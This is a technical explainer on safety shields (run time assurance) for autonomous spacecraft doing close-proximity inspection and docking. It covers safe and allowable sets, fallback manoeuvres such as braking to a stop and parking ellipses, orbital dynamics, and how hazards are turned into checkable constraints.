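# Designing a safety shield for autonomous spacecraft: safe sets, the brake-to-stop fallback and the trusted core

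## What a safety shield is and how spacecraft move near each other

A safety shield is a small piece of verified software that sits between a spacecraft's thrusters and its primary controller, which may be a neural network, a planning program or a person at a console. Engineers design the shield on the assumption that the primary controller's commands may be wrong. The shield checks every command before the thrusters act on it, and blocks or changes any command that would leave it unable to guarantee safety. Many aerospace engineers call this "run time assurance". "Safety filter" and "guardrail" are also common terms, and "Simplex architecture" usually means a shield that switches between two complete controllers.

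The guarantee depends on a fallback, which is a manoeuvre or control law, verified in advance, that the shield can switch to at any moment. For a robot on a factory floor, the obvious fallback is to brake until it stops. Spacecraft that fly close to one another to inspect, refuel or dock can also brake, but this is more complicated because both vehicles are orbiting the Earth. Close-range accidents can happen even without machine learning. In 2005, the DART spacecraft collided with a passive satellite after a series of faults during a pre-programmed rendezvous (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025, *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*).

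### The loop

A shielded spacecraft repeats the same cycle for as long as it flies:

1. Navigation software estimates the state, which here means position and velocity relative to the target, six numbers in all.
2. The primary controller reads the estimate and proposes a command: so much thrust along each axis.
3. The shield predicts where the spacecraft would be one time step later if the thrusters carried out that command, and checks whether the fallback would still work from there.
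4. If it would, the shield passes the command unchanged. If it would not, the shield either substitutes the fallback's command or computes the acceptable command closest to the proposed one.
5. The thrusters fire, the spacecraft moves, and navigation produces a new estimate.

*Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues, 2021) describes this loop for a small spacecraft approaching another.

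The shield needs to look only one step ahead. Suppose the fallback works from the spacecraft's present state. The shield lets a command through only if the fallback will also work from the state that command leads to. If the command fails this check, the shield can use the fallback immediately. So if the fallback works at the start, the spacecraft will always have a working fallback, however badly the primary controller behaves. This argument doesn't depend on how the primary controller picks its commands, so the same shield can work with a neural network or a human pilot.

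The argument does assume that the state estimate is right to within a known error, the thrusters deliver the force requested, the processor finishes on time, and the model of the motion is close to the truth. Together with the shield and the fallback, these make up the trusted core, which is everything that must work for the guarantee to hold. The guarantee also covers only the constraints that somebody wrote down. For example, a shield with no rule about the Sun will let the primary controller point a delicate camera at it.

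Spacecraft have long had a safe mode, which resembles a crude safety shield. When a spacecraft detects a fault, it turns its solar panels towards the Sun and tries to contact the ground. Hobbs and colleagues class this as a rudimentary form of run time assurance. Safe mode protects the power supply, but it interrupts the mission, and pointing the panels at the Sun does not keep a drifting spacecraft away from its neighbour.

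### Why engineers shield a network instead of proving it safe

These neural networks are fairly small. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes typical ones as having two to six hidden layers of 32 to 512 nodes. Engineers train them by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error over thousands to millions of simulated flights, and then usually freeze them, so that the same input always gives the same output.

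It is hard to prove that a neural network is safe in flight because each command it gives changes the state that determines the next one. An analyst has to take a whole region of starting states, bound every command the network could give within it, calculate the region those commands lead to, and repeat the process for each time step. The bounds are rarely exact, and the excess accumulates over many steps until the region is too large to prove anything useful about. According to the same 2026 paper, formal methods for neural networks still cover only small state spaces and short time horizons, so they are impractical for complex spacecraft control, although researchers have managed a proof for a network that docks in two dimensions.

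With a shield, the engineer verifies the shield and its fallback, which are simpler than the network. The proof still holds if someone retrains or replaces the network, but it gives no assurance that the network does its job well. A sound shield may override a poor network for the whole mission, so that the spacecraft stays safe but achieves nothing.

The US Air Force Research Laboratory announced in July that a neural network had controlled the orientation of a CubeSat, a small standardised satellite, in orbit (AFRL, 2026). Controlling orientation is less risky than controlling where a spacecraft goes, because an orientation error mostly threatens power and communications, while an error in the spacecraft's path can cause a collision.

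AstroForge, an asteroid-mining company, plans to hand over much more control to its AI system, Solo. According to a company statement quoted in Wall (2026), *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*, Solo will run on top of conventional deterministic flight software. Early in 2027, it will fly a mission named Autonomy-1 with no commands from the ground after the spacecraft separates from its rocket. Before that, Solo is to travel on another AstroForge spacecraft, DeepSpace-2, in shadow mode, in which the computer records Solo's decisions but does not execute them.

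The launch schedule may reverse that order. DeepSpace-2 shares a rocket with the lunar lander IM-3, which *Dodging bullets and firing blanks* (Foust, 2026) reported in October had slipped into 2027. Zacks Equity Research's *LUNR Q3 Earnings Call Highlights Growth and 2027 Outlook* gives the lander's new target as March or April. Autonomy-1's rocket, Stoke Space's Nova Pathfinder, has never flown, and its upper stage still needed tank and engine tests in October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Stoke Space moves Nova upper stage to Moses Lake for testing*. If DeepSpace-2 keeps its place beside the lander and Nova flies on time, the trial could come only weeks before DeepSpace-2, the mission it is meant to prepare for, or even after it.

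Conventional code underneath an AI system is a shield only if it refuses commands that would leave the spacecraft with no safe option. *Flight Software at AstroForge*, which Gialich wrote before the company announced Solo, lists the flight software's duties as staying within thermal and power limits, handling hardware failures and keeping operators informed. These duties are closer to those of safe mode than to checking where the spacecraft is heading.

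### Legal now, and already too late

A car approaching a wall shows most of what "the fallback would still work from there" means precisely. The car is moving at 20 m/s, and its only rule is not to touch the wall. Its brakes can slow it by 8 m/s every second, so it needs 25 m to stop. At 40 m from the wall, the driver still has time to spare. If the car is still moving at 20 m/s when it is 20 m from the wall, it hasn't broken the rule yet, but it will crash. Even with the brakes fully on, it will reach the wall at about 9 m/s.

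The *allowable set* is the set of all states that break no constraint at this moment. Dunlap and colleagues write each constraint as a function $\varphi_i$ of the state $\boldsymbol{x}$ that is zero or positive when the state satisfies the constraint, so that

$$\mathcal{C}_A = \{\boldsymbol{x} : \varphi_i(\boldsymbol{x}) \ge 0 \text{ for every } i\}.$$

The car is in the allowable set at both 40 m and 20 m. The *safe set* $\mathcal{C}_S$ is the part of the allowable set from which the vehicle can stay within the constraints forever, given the limits of its brakes or thrusters. The car is in the safe set at 40 m but not at 20 m. A shield that checked only the rule about the wall would let the driver continue until no command could keep the car from hitting it.

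Whether the car is in the safe set depends on its hardware as well as its position and speed. If its braking were half as strong, its stopping distance would be 50 m, and the car at 40 m would be outside the safe set even though its position and speed were unchanged.

A set is *invariant* under a control law if a system that starts inside it and follows that law never leaves:

$$\boldsymbol{x}(t_0) \in \mathcal{C}_S \implies \boldsymbol{x}(t) \in \mathcal{C}_S \text{ for all } t \ge t_0.$$

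Whether a set is invariant depends on the control law. The car's safe set is invariant under "brake fully, then stay put" but not under "keep your foot on the accelerator". Control engineers call a set control invariant if at least one control law within the actuators' limits keeps the system inside it. The one-step check relies on this property.

Designers can sometimes write the constraints so that the allowable set and the safe set are the same. For the car, the constraint could be a speed limit that falls as the wall gets nearer, gradually enough that the brakes can always keep the car under it. A driver who is within the limit can then always stay within it. Dunlap and colleagues do this for docking, and the two sets are the same for the speed limits and thrust they use.

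More often the safe set is hard to compute, especially when the state has many components. Engineers then start from a *backup set*, a small and simple set of states already known to be safe indefinitely, and design the fallback to end there. For the car, the backup set is every position short of the wall at zero speed with the handbrake on. If a simulated braking manoeuvre reaches this set without touching the wall, the simulation can end there because the car will stay safe from then on.

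Authors use these terms differently. Hobbs and colleagues (2025) define the "safe set" as the states that satisfy every constraint, which is the allowable set in this report. An assessor who reads that a controller "stays in the safe set" should find out which of the two sets the writer means.

The fallback also has several names. A brake-to-stop fallback brings velocity relative to the target or the surroundings to zero. "Brake-to-stop floor", which presents the manoeuvre as guaranteeing a minimum level of safety, is not a standard term. Spacecraft engineers usually write "backup controller", which covers any verified control law, including those that never stop the vehicle. In robotics the usual phrase is "safe stop". Self-driving car engineers use "fail-safe trajectory" for a path to safety that the car keeps ready. They also use "minimum-risk condition", which strictly means the state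 the car ends up in, not the manoeuvre used to reach it.

### Motion around a target in orbit

The running example is the spacecraft that Dunlap and colleagues simulate, used here as an inspector that circles and examines a target. It has a mass of 12 kg and can push with up to 1 N in either direction along each of three axes. This gives it an acceleration of up to about 0.083 m/s² along each axis, roughly a hundredth of what a car's brakes achieve, so changing its speed by 1 m/s along one axis takes 12 seconds at full thrust. The target moves on a circular low Earth orbit with a mean motion $n$ (the angle it sweeps around the Earth each second) of 0.001027 rad/s, so one orbit lasts about 102 minutes.

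Engineers describe the inspector's position in the Hill frame, a set of axes with its origin at the target's centre of mass. The $x$ axis is radial and points away from the Earth. The $y$ axis is along-track, in the direction of the target's motion, and the $z$ axis is cross-track, at right angles to the orbital plane. The frame turns once per orbit as the target circles the Earth. Researchers often call the target the "chief" and the inspector the "deputy".

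In this frame the inspector obeys, to a good approximation, the Clohessy-Wiltshire equations. A dot over a letter means a rate of change, two dots an acceleration, and $F_x$, $F_y$ and $F_z$ are the thrusts:

$$\ddot{x} = 3n^2x + 2n\dot{y} + F_x/m$$

$$\ddot{y} = -2n\dot{x} + F_y/m$$

$$\ddot{z} = -n^2z + F_z/m$$

The term $3n^2x$ pushes the inspector away from the target's altitude. Above the target, the Earth's gravity is a little weaker and the centrifugal force in the rotating frame is a little stronger, so the inspector is pushed further up. Below the target, both differences reverse and push it further down. At 100 m the push is about 0.0003 m/s². This is small but continuous, so an inspector that stops directly above its target does not stay there.

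The two terms with $2n$ appear because the frame rotates. Moving forward along the track pushes the inspector outward ($2n\dot{y}$), and moving outward pushes it backward ($-2n\dot{x}$). A pilot who thrusts towards a target ahead will therefore start to climb and then fall back. At 1 m/s, either acceleration is about 0.002 m/s².

Cross-track motion is the simplest. The term $-n^2z$ pulls the inspector back towards the plane of the target's orbit like a weak spring, so without thrust the inspector swings from one side of the plane to the other and back once per orbit. No term contains $y$ itself, because a spacecraft a little ahead on the same circular orbit is subject to the same forces as the target and stays the same distance from it.

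In the running example, the inspector is 100 m above the target and moving along the track at 1 m/s. The orbital terms add up to about 3 per cent of the maximum acceleration from its thrusters, so over a few seconds it coasts in nearly a straight line at nearly constant speed. At 10 km and 10 m/s, the outer limits that Dunlap and colleagues set, the same terms can take up more than 60 per cent of the thrust available along the radial axis.

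The equations hold only for a target on a circular orbit and for separations that are small compared with the distance to the Earth's centre. They also assume that both vehicles are points and that the thrusters can push along any axis, whichever way the inspector is facing. An inspector with a single engine would have to turn before it could brake, so its safe set would be smaller.

One family of solutions, called parking ellipses, is important for shields. If the inspector starts 100 m above the target with a backward along-track speed of $2nx$, about 0.2 m/s, and its thrusters are off, the first equation becomes $\ddot{x} = 3n^2x - 4n^2x = -n^2x$. The outward push has become a pull towards the target's altitude, and the inspector follows a closed ellipse that reaches 100 m above and below the target and 200 m ahead and behind, completing one lap per orbit. The inspector keeps moving but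 stays on the ellipse without using fuel, so the set of such ellipses is invariant without thrust. Dunlap and colleagues use this set as their backup set, the counterpart to the parked car.

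## Turning hazards into constraints a computer can check

Engineers derive a shield's constraints from a hazard analysis. They list the losses they want to prevent, identify the conditions that could cause each loss, and write a requirement against each condition, usually as a sentence containing "shall". Then they turn each requirement into one of the functions $\varphi_i$ that define the allowable set.

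### From a sentence to an inequality

The most obvious hazard is that the inspector hits the target. Dunlap, van Wijk and Hobbs (2023), in *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection*, write the requirement as "each deputy spacecraft shall not collide with the chief". A computer cannot evaluate the word "collide", so they enclose each spacecraft in a sphere with a radius of 5 m and require that the spheres do not overlap. If $\boldsymbol{p}$ is the inspector's position relative to the target, and $r_d$ and $r_c$ are the two radii, this becomes

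$$\varphi_1 = \lVert\boldsymbol{p}\rVert - (r_d + r_c) \ge 0.$$

The inequality forbids some positions that the sentence allows, because a 12 kg CubeSat is less than half a metre long and could pass 9 m from the target's centre without touching it. It is also too weak, because an inspector 11 m away and heading straight in at 1 m/s satisfies it but needs about 6 m to stop. The shield therefore enforces a version, derived in a later section, that includes the braking distance.

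Hobbs and colleagues used a risk-based hazard analysis to draw up eleven constraints for STARS, the Air Force Research Laboratory programme behind much of this work. The first is separation. The others cover speed near the target, distance from it, passive safety, speed along each axis, pointing sensors at the Sun, communication with the ground, temperature, battery charge, rotation rate and fuel.

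The table shows the constraints on the inspector's path and fuel, with the values from the 2023 paper. $r$ is the distance to the target in metres, $v$ is the speed in metres per second and $\theta$ is the angle between the camera's axis and the Sun. The last column applies each constraint to the inspector from the previous section, which is 100 m above the target and moving along the track at 1 m/s.

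| Hazard | Inequality | Inspector at 100 m and 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Hits the target | $r - 10 \ge 0$ | 90 m to spare |
| Approaches too fast to recover from a fault | $0.2 + 2nr - v \ge 0$ | 0.6 m/s too fast |
| Strays from the work area | $1000 - r \ge 0$ | 900 m to spare |
| Manoeuvres too aggressively | $1 - v_i^2 \ge 0$ on each axis | exactly at the limit |
| Blinds its camera | $\theta - 30^\circ \ge 0$ | depends on where the Sun is |
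| Drifts into the target without thrust | $\min r(t) - 10 \ge 0$ over the next 500 s | 90 m to spare |
| Runs out of fuel | $20 - \Delta v \ge 0$ | depends on fuel already used |

The inspector breaks the second rule because the speed limit is only about 0.4 m/s at 100 m and does not reach 1 m/s until 390 m. The slope of the limit, $2n$, equals the highest ratio of speed to distance on a parking ellipse in the target's orbital plane, which occurs at the top and bottom of the ellipse, so such an ellipse of any size satisfies this rule.

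The same written requirement can become quite different inequalities. Hobbs and colleagues report that the intent of their requirements mostly stayed the same during the programme, while the formal meaning changed with the shield and the task. In the 2023 paper, for example, the camera always faces the target, so the Sun rule limits where the inspector may fly. It must stay out of a cone that extends from the target away from the Sun. The cone turns once per orbit, so an inspector holding still in the orbital plane is inside it for about 17 minutes in every 102. *Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering* (McQuinn, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) lets the spacecraft turn independently of its path, so its Sun rule limits where the spacecraft may point, and adds a buffer of 10 degrees.

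### How long is "never"?

To check passive safety, the shield predicts how the spacecraft would drift if it lost all thrust now. It calculates the drift from the exact solution of the Clohessy-Wiltshire equations and finds the closest approach to the target. Dunlap and colleagues point out that this check guarantees safety for all time only if the prediction runs forever. They predict 500 seconds ahead, about a twelfth of an orbit.

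A 500-second prediction can miss a collision. Suppose the inspector is 200 m ahead of the target, moving outward at 5 cm/s, when its thrusters fail. After 500 seconds it is still about 189 m away, so it easily passes the check. But a spacecraft moving outward also drifts backward along its orbit, and the inspector hits the target 51 minutes after the failure, or half an orbit later. An assessor should ask for the prediction time as well as the formula. Whether a stopped spacecraft is passively safe also depends on where it stopped, as the next section explains.

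### Battery and fuel

The battery rule looks as simple as separation: the stored energy $E$ must stay above a minimum, so $E - E_{\min} \ge 0$. The difficulty is that the shield can influence the charge only slowly. A torque changes the rotation rate, which changes the angle of the solar panels, which changes the power coming in, which finally changes the charge. If the panels face away from the Sun, a small turn makes no difference at all, so the formula does not indicate which way to turn. McQuinn and colleagues solve this by adding the angle $\theta_{SI}$ between the panels and the Sun:

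$$E - E_{\min} - \delta_2\,\theta_{SI} \ge 0.$$

The spacecraft must hold more charge in reserve the further its panels point from the Sun, and the constant $\delta_2$ sets how much. In a simulation without a shield, the battery fell from 7.3 kJ to the 1 kJ minimum in about 400 seconds and never recovered. With the shield, it stayed above the minimum.

The model leaves out eclipses, when the Earth blocks the Sun. In low Earth orbit, an eclipse can last around 35 minutes. The spacecraft would use about 31 kJ in that time at the model's constant 15 W load, so a minimum of 1 kJ would be far too low for a real flight.

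Fuel is harder to constrain because, unlike distance or battery charge, it can't be recovered. Dunlap and colleagues measure fuel use as $\Delta v$, the total change in speed that the thrusters have produced, and allow 20 m/s. The running example would reach this limit after 240 seconds of full thrust along one axis. At the limit, only zero thrust satisfies the constraint, even if the inspector needs thrust to avoid the target. A shield that enforced the fuel limit like the other constraints would eventually be unable to enforce any of them.

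The shield leaves fuel out of the safe set and handles it with a separate switch. It continually predicts how much fuel the inspector spacecraft would need to reach the nearest parking ellipse. Just before that amount plus the fuel already used would exceed the limit, the shield permanently hands control from the primary controller to a fallback that flies to the ellipse. In a 7,000-second simulation with a controller designed to waste fuel, the switch came in time, and total fuel use stopped rising once the inspector reached the ellipse. The ellipse keeps the inspector clear of the target but may still take it through the Sun cone.

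### Zones, permission and aborts

Space agencies had rules for flying close to other spacecraft long before spacecraft carried neural networks. According to NASA, the International Space Station's rules for new visiting vehicles date from the mid-1990s, when the European and Japanese space agencies (ESA and JAXA) proposed building resupply craft. The rules define an approach ellipsoid several kilometres wide and, inside it, a keep-out sphere with a radius of 200 m.

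*A Fault Management Strategy for Autonomous Rendezvous and Capture with the ISS* (Sargent, Mitchell and colleagues, 2011) shows how the rules apply to the Cygnus cargo spacecraft. Mission control must authorise each main stage before it begins, and Cygnus pauses at hold points on the way in, including one at 250 m, just outside the sphere. Until the final approach starts, the path Cygnus would drift along after any manoeuvre must stay outside the ellipsoid for at least 24 hours. Until Cygnus has permission to enter the sphere, that path must also stay outside the sphere for four orbits, or about six hours.

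Cygnus must also be able to abort at any time. The main requirements are:

- It must leave the ellipsoid within 90 minutes and stay out for at least 24 hours.
- An abort that starts outside the sphere must not take it into the sphere.
- After an abort inside the sphere, its distance from the station must keep increasing while it is in the ellipsoid.

Throughout free flight, the spacecraft must stay at least 1.829 m (six feet) from every part of the station except the robotic arm that catches it.

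For each phase of Cygnus's approach, engineers worked out a region of states from which a pre-planned abort burn would satisfy all of these sentences. They described the region with linear limits on position, velocity and the size of Cygnus's orbit relative to the station's, which determines how fast Cygnus drifts. The onboard computer only has to test a matrix inequality instead of checking each sentence separately, and it triggers the abort before Cygnus reaches a state where aborting would no longer be safe. Because the fallback works throughout the region, the region is much closer to a safe set than to an allowable set.

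ESA has written separate guidelines for missions without crew because standards meant for astronauts are often too expensive for commercial servicing. Countries are free to adopt the guidelines, which ESA updated in 2024 and supplies in full on request. *Close-Proximity Operations Design, Analysis, and Validation for Non-Cooperative Targets* (Vasconcelos, Gaggi and colleagues, 2025) applies the concepts to ClearSpace-1, a mission designed to capture a discarded payload adapter.

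ClearSpace-1 has an approach zone with a radius of 1 km and a keep-out zone with a radius of 6 m. The keep-out radius is the worst-case sum of the two spacecraft's radii plus 50 per cent, which would give 15 m for the running example. Ground controllers decide whether the spacecraft may enter each zone. Before it enters the keep-out zone, they need evidence that it can estimate and control its position and orientation relative to the target. The spacecraft makes the final decision, to begin the capture, by itself.

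Inside the keep-out zone, the spacecraft must follow an approach corridor, which lies within a wider abort corridor. If it leaves the approach corridor but stays in the abort corridor, it cancels the approach and retreats to a point from which it can try again. If it also leaves the abort corridor, it fires its thrusters to get onto a path that is safe without further thrust. Very close to the target, leaving the approach corridor leads straight to an abort. After the "point of no return", an abort is no longer possible, so a shield's guarantee has to end there.

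### The corridor as a formula

Meinert, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Control Barrier Functions for Safe Free-Flying Robotic Spacecraft Operations*, turn these zones into inequalities. The approach corridor is a cone with its tip at the target. If $\boldsymbol{d}$ is a vector of length one along the cone's axis, $\boldsymbol{r}$ the spacecraft's position and $\psi$ the angle from the axis to the edge, then

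$$h_{AC} = \boldsymbol{d}^{\top}\boldsymbol{r} - \lVert\boldsymbol{r}\rVert\cos\psi \ge 0.$$

The first term is the distance to the target multiplied by the cosine of the spacecraft's angle from the axis, so the inequality holds when that angle is no more than $\psi$. They use 5 degrees, which leaves about 8.7 m on either side of the axis at 100 m from the target and 1.7 m at 20 m. The axis points in a fixed direction relative to the stars while the Hill frame turns, so $\boldsymbol{d}$ changes with time, and the shield needs a clock as well as a state estimate.

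A second inequality sets a collision avoidance zone, a sphere of radius $R_{CAZ}$ that the body of the spacecraft must never enter:

$$h_{CAZ} = \lVert\boldsymbol{r}\rVert^2 - R_{CAZ}^2 \ge 0.$$

Together, the two limits allow the spacecraft to approach within a cone with its tip cut off. The spacecraft may enter the larger keep-out zone through the corridor. It then stops outside the inner sphere and reaches across the remaining gap with a robotic arm. In 100 simulated approaches to targets tumbling at different rates, the spacecraft stayed within both limits every time.

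### When constraints conflict

Constraints that are easy to satisfy individually may be impossible to satisfy together. Dunlap and colleagues found this when they simulated five inspectors, each with its own shield, from 2,000 sets of starting states. In 9.05 per cent of the runs, the inspectors broke at least one constraint, always because of a rule against pointing at another inspector with the Sun behind it. The formula for that rule assumed that an inspector could use its full acceleration to obey it, which was not possible when the inspector had to avoid two forbidden cones at once. When the researchers removed the rule, or gave all five inspectors a single shared shield, every run succeeded.

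Designers decide in advance which constraints are hard, meaning they must always hold, and which are soft, meaning they may be violated when no command satisfies every constraint. McQuinn and colleagues soften a constraint $c \ge 0$ by replacing it with $c \ge \delta$, where $\delta$ can be negative, and adding a penalty $p\delta^2$ to the quantity that the shield minimises. They suggest setting $p$ to around $10^{12}$, so that the shield loosens the constraint only when it has no alternative.

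They made ground contact a soft constraint because a satellite needs to communicate with a ground station only at certain times. In one run, the satellite broke the antenna rule at about 1,100 seconds. When they repeated the run with the Sun rule soft instead, the camera entered the forbidden cone at about 1,800 seconds. They write that the antenna rule then held, but the plot caption also lists antenna and battery violations, so softening one rule may not have been enough to prevent violations of the others. With ground contact soft, 98.32 per cent of 5,000 runs met all the hard constraints; lost contact did not count as a failure.

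The priority order is a judgement about which loss would be worse, and the STARS team wanted operators to be able to change it. The prototype interface that Hobbs and colleagues describe lets operators reorder constraints, set limits and switch rules off. Each change alters the safe set. If an operator shrinks the work area from 1,000 m to 300 m while the inspector is 500 m away, the inspector immediately violates the new limit. The software that accepts new settings therefore belongs in the trusted core and should reject any settings that the current state cannot satisfy.

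### How constraints go wrong

If the hazard analysis misses a hazard, the shield won't protect against it. The STARS list, for example, has no rule about thruster exhaust, although a spacecraft that brakes in front of its target fires its thrusters towards the target. The sign of a missing hazard is damage or a near miss while the log shows every constraint satisfied. A list can also set the right limits on where the spacecraft may go but leave out hardware failures. *Architecting Autonomy for Safe Microgravity Free-Flyer Inspection* (Albee, Sternberg and colleagues, 2025) simulated a small inspector that had to stay within a corridor near a space station. The inspector coped when one of its twelve thrusters failed. When four failed, it left the corridor and hit the station, because its controller was still planning with a model in which those four worked.

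A keep-out zone can also forbid the docking it is supposed to protect. The separation rule in the table has this problem, since no spacecraft can dock while staying 10 m away. The shield will override every approach at the same distance, so the mission will never finish, even though its safety record will look perfect. Operators may then be tempted to switch the rule off for the last few metres, where a collision is most likely. JAXA's servicing standard avoids the contradiction by defining a keep-out zone as a region where *unintended* entry is forbidden. A computer cannot check intention, so designers have to replace it with conditions the computer can check, such as a recorded permission to enter and a position inside the corridor.

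The third mistake is to constrain something the spacecraft cannot measure. ClearSpace-1 starts its approach with a camera that gives only the direction to the target, and gets good distance measurements once its radar is in range. A rule about distance means little before then. Similarly, a shield that calculates fuel use from commanded thrust will be wrong if the thrusters deliver something else. In flight, the calculated margin may jump whenever the estimate does, causing overrides for no visible reason, or it may stay positive while the real margin disappears. A simulation with realistic sensors can expose this, because engineers can compare the shield's margin with the true one. McQuinn and colleagues gave their shield exact measurements, so their tests could not have revealed it. Meinert and colleagues deal with part of the problem by adding a constraint that keeps the target within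 5 degrees of the sensor's axis, so that the spacecraft does not lose sight of it.

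## Choosing the fallback, and when a stopped spacecraft is safe

The shield can permit a state only if the fallback works from there, so the choice of fallback determines how much freedom the primary controller gets. A usable fallback satisfies four requirements:

1. It works from every state the shield permits, including those at the very edge of the permitted region, where the shield is most likely to need it.
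2. It breaks no hard constraint on the way.
3. It ends in the backup set, where the spacecraft can stay safely for as long as necessary.
4. It does not depend on the primary controller.

In *Fast, Safe, and Propellant-Efficient Spacecraft Planning under Clohessy-Wiltshire-Hill Dynamics*, Starek, Schmerling and colleagues (2016) combine the first three in their definition of a safe state. A state is safe if, even under the worst conditions and failures, the vehicle has a collision-free path from that state to a set of states where it can remain indefinitely. They stress "indefinitely" because a path that is safe for ten minutes may still lead to a collision later.

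The fourth requirement is easy to break by accident. A fallback that follows the network's last planned path, or relies on an obstacle map the network produced, inherits the network's errors. On a 12 kg spacecraft, the fallback must also share thrusters, fuel and navigation with the primary controller, so a network that wastes fuel can disable the fallback without giving a command that looks dangerous.

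### Where stopping works, and where it doesn't

A wheeled robot on a level floor stays where it stopped, even with the power off. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, put braking first in an ordered list of fallbacks for ground robots. If the shield rejects every available action, the robot brakes. The next options are to back up to the last state that had an acceptable action, to search again among more candidates, and finally to ask a person to take over. Stopping first leaves as much time as necessary for these steps. Zhong and colleagues also want developers to report how often a robot uses each fallback, because a robot that stops constantly may be safe but isn't useful.

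A robot flying inside a space station has no friction to hold it in place, but it drifts only slowly if it stops and loses power. At 10 m above the station's centre of mass, orbital effects take about four minutes to move it 1 m, ignoring the air, and by then it is moving at less than 1 cm/s.

A walking robot would fall over if it cut its power. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) instead use a fallback that brings the robot to a stable stance with both feet on the ground. If the fallback starts mid-stride, the robot may fall before it reaches that stance. They call the set of states from which the manoeuvre succeeds with at least a chosen probability the "safe-stoppable envelope".

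The envelope is too complicated to calculate exactly, so Sun and colleagues estimate it. They take states from the robot's normal work, trigger the fallback from each one in simulation, and train a neural network to predict whether the stop will succeed. Failures are rare, so they concentrate the simulations on states where the network's predictions are poor. With the same amount of data, this raised the share of unsafe states the network recognised from 78.3 to 87.9 per cent in simulation. In recordings from the real robot, it recognised 94.1 per cent. A stricter threshold can raise the simulated figure above 99 per cent, but this causes more unnecessary stops.

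*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) adds a second fallback for when a humanoid robot can no longer stop. Two networks predict whether a stop will succeed, and the robot attempts one only if both have predicted success over several recent time steps. Otherwise it switches its joints to damping, which resists their movement as it falls. In 179,650 simulated stops starting from recorded human movements, the robot stopped safely 96.4 per cent of the time. Together, the two networks wrongly predicted success for 3.89 per cent of the stops that would have failed.

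These networks estimate where the fallback works, so they can't give the guarantee a shield needs. Long and colleagues' design also depends less on the primary controller than Sun and colleagues' does. Long and colleagues trained their stopping controller and networks once, on walking, and reused them without retraining while another controller made the robot copy human movements. Sun and colleagues train their monitor on the states that arise in one particular task, so a new primary controller could take the robot into states the monitor wasn't trained on.

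### Three ways to stop 100 m from the target

Suppose the inspector from the running example brakes to rest relative to the target, 100 m away, and then loses all thrust. Its motion after that depends on its direction from the target.

| Where it stopped | After losing thrust | Cost of holding still with thrust |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m ahead, on the along-track axis | Stays there | Nothing |
| 100 m above | Climbs to 700 m above the target, and is 3.8 km behind it after one orbit | 1.9 m/s per orbit |
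| 100 m to the side, on the cross-track axis | Comes within 10 m of the target after about 24 minutes, moving at 0.10 m/s | 0.6 m/s per orbit |

These figures come from the exact solution of the Clohessy-Wiltshire equations, the same one that Dunlap and colleagues use to check passive safety. For an inspector that starts at rest at $(x_0, y_0, z_0)$, it reduces to

$$x(t) = (4 - 3\cos nt)\,x_0$$

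$$y(t) = y_0 + 6(\sin nt - nt)\,x_0$$

$$z(t) = z_0\cos nt$$

An inspector at rest above the target goes around the Earth at the same angular rate as the target, which is too fast for a circular orbit at its greater altitude. Without thrust, it climbs, takes longer than the target to complete an orbit, and falls behind. It leaves the 1,000 m work area without hitting the target. Holding position requires continuous thrust, though less than half a per cent of what is available along the radial axis. This uses 1.9 m/s per orbit, so the 20 m/s fuel allowance would last about 18 hours.

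The inspector that stopped to the side is on an orbit slightly tilted relative to the target's. The two orbits cross, and both spacecraft reach the crossing point at the same time, a quarter of an orbit after the stop. The collision is slow, but a 12 kg spacecraft moving at 10 cm/s can still damage a solar panel or an antenna.

The 500-second passive safety check does not detect this collision when the inspector stops, because it predicts that the inspector will still be 87 m away after 500 seconds. A later check will detect the problem about 16 minutes after the stop, when the inspector has drifted to within 58 m, but the warning helps only if the thrusters still work. The check needs to cover at least a quarter of an orbit to catch this case, and much longer to catch slow drift along the track.

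An inspector that stops ahead of the target will stay there only if it stops very precisely. A remaining forward speed of 5 mm/s first carries it away from the target, but also puts it on a slightly higher, slower orbit. It soon begins to fall back, and comes within 10 m of the target after about 82 minutes. An inspector that stops completely, but 1 m too high, comes that close after about four hours. A brake-to-stop fallback that ends on the along-track axis therefore needs either working thrusters to correct the drift or a final velocity chosen so that the drift leads away from the target.

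### Parking ellipses

A parking ellipse avoids the cost of holding still. The inspector follows a closed path centred on the target if its velocity satisfies two conditions:

$$\dot{y} = -2nx, \qquad \dot{x} = +\frac{n}{2}\,y.$$

The first condition gives the inspector the same orbital period as the target, so the path closes. The second centres the path on the target. An inspector at rest 100 m above the target can join an ellipse by accelerating backward to about 0.2 m/s, which takes 2.5 seconds at full thrust. Holding still there uses as much fuel in 11 minutes.

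Dunlap and colleagues give the second condition correctly in their 2021 docking paper, but their 2023 inspection paper has a minus sign where there should be a plus. The control law a few lines later has the correct sign. With the minus sign, the path still closes, but its centre is twice as far along the track as the inspector's starting position. If the inspector starts 87 m above the target and 100 m ahead of it, it collides with the target after about 15 minutes.

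Even with the correct signs, the two conditions don't guarantee separation, because they say nothing about cross-track motion. The inspector at rest 100 m to the side satisfies both. Its $x$, $y$ and velocity are all zero, so its "ellipse" has collapsed into a line through the target. In general, the path's projection onto the target's orbital plane is an ellipse with a half-height of

$$b = \sqrt{x^2 + (y/2)^2},$$

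and its distance from the target varies between $b$ and $2b$. If $b$ is more than 10 m, the path stays clear whatever the cross-track motion.

The fallback in the 2023 paper adjusts the inspector's velocity to satisfy the two conditions at its current position. If the inspector were stopped directly to the side of the target, the fallback would make no correction, and the inspector would drift into the target. The 2021 paper excludes this case by limiting which ellipses belong to the backup set. Under that paper's speed limit, an ellipse qualifies only if its cross-track swing is no more than about 3.5 times $b$. A designer who uses the 2023 controller should add a similar condition and check it before the fallback starts.

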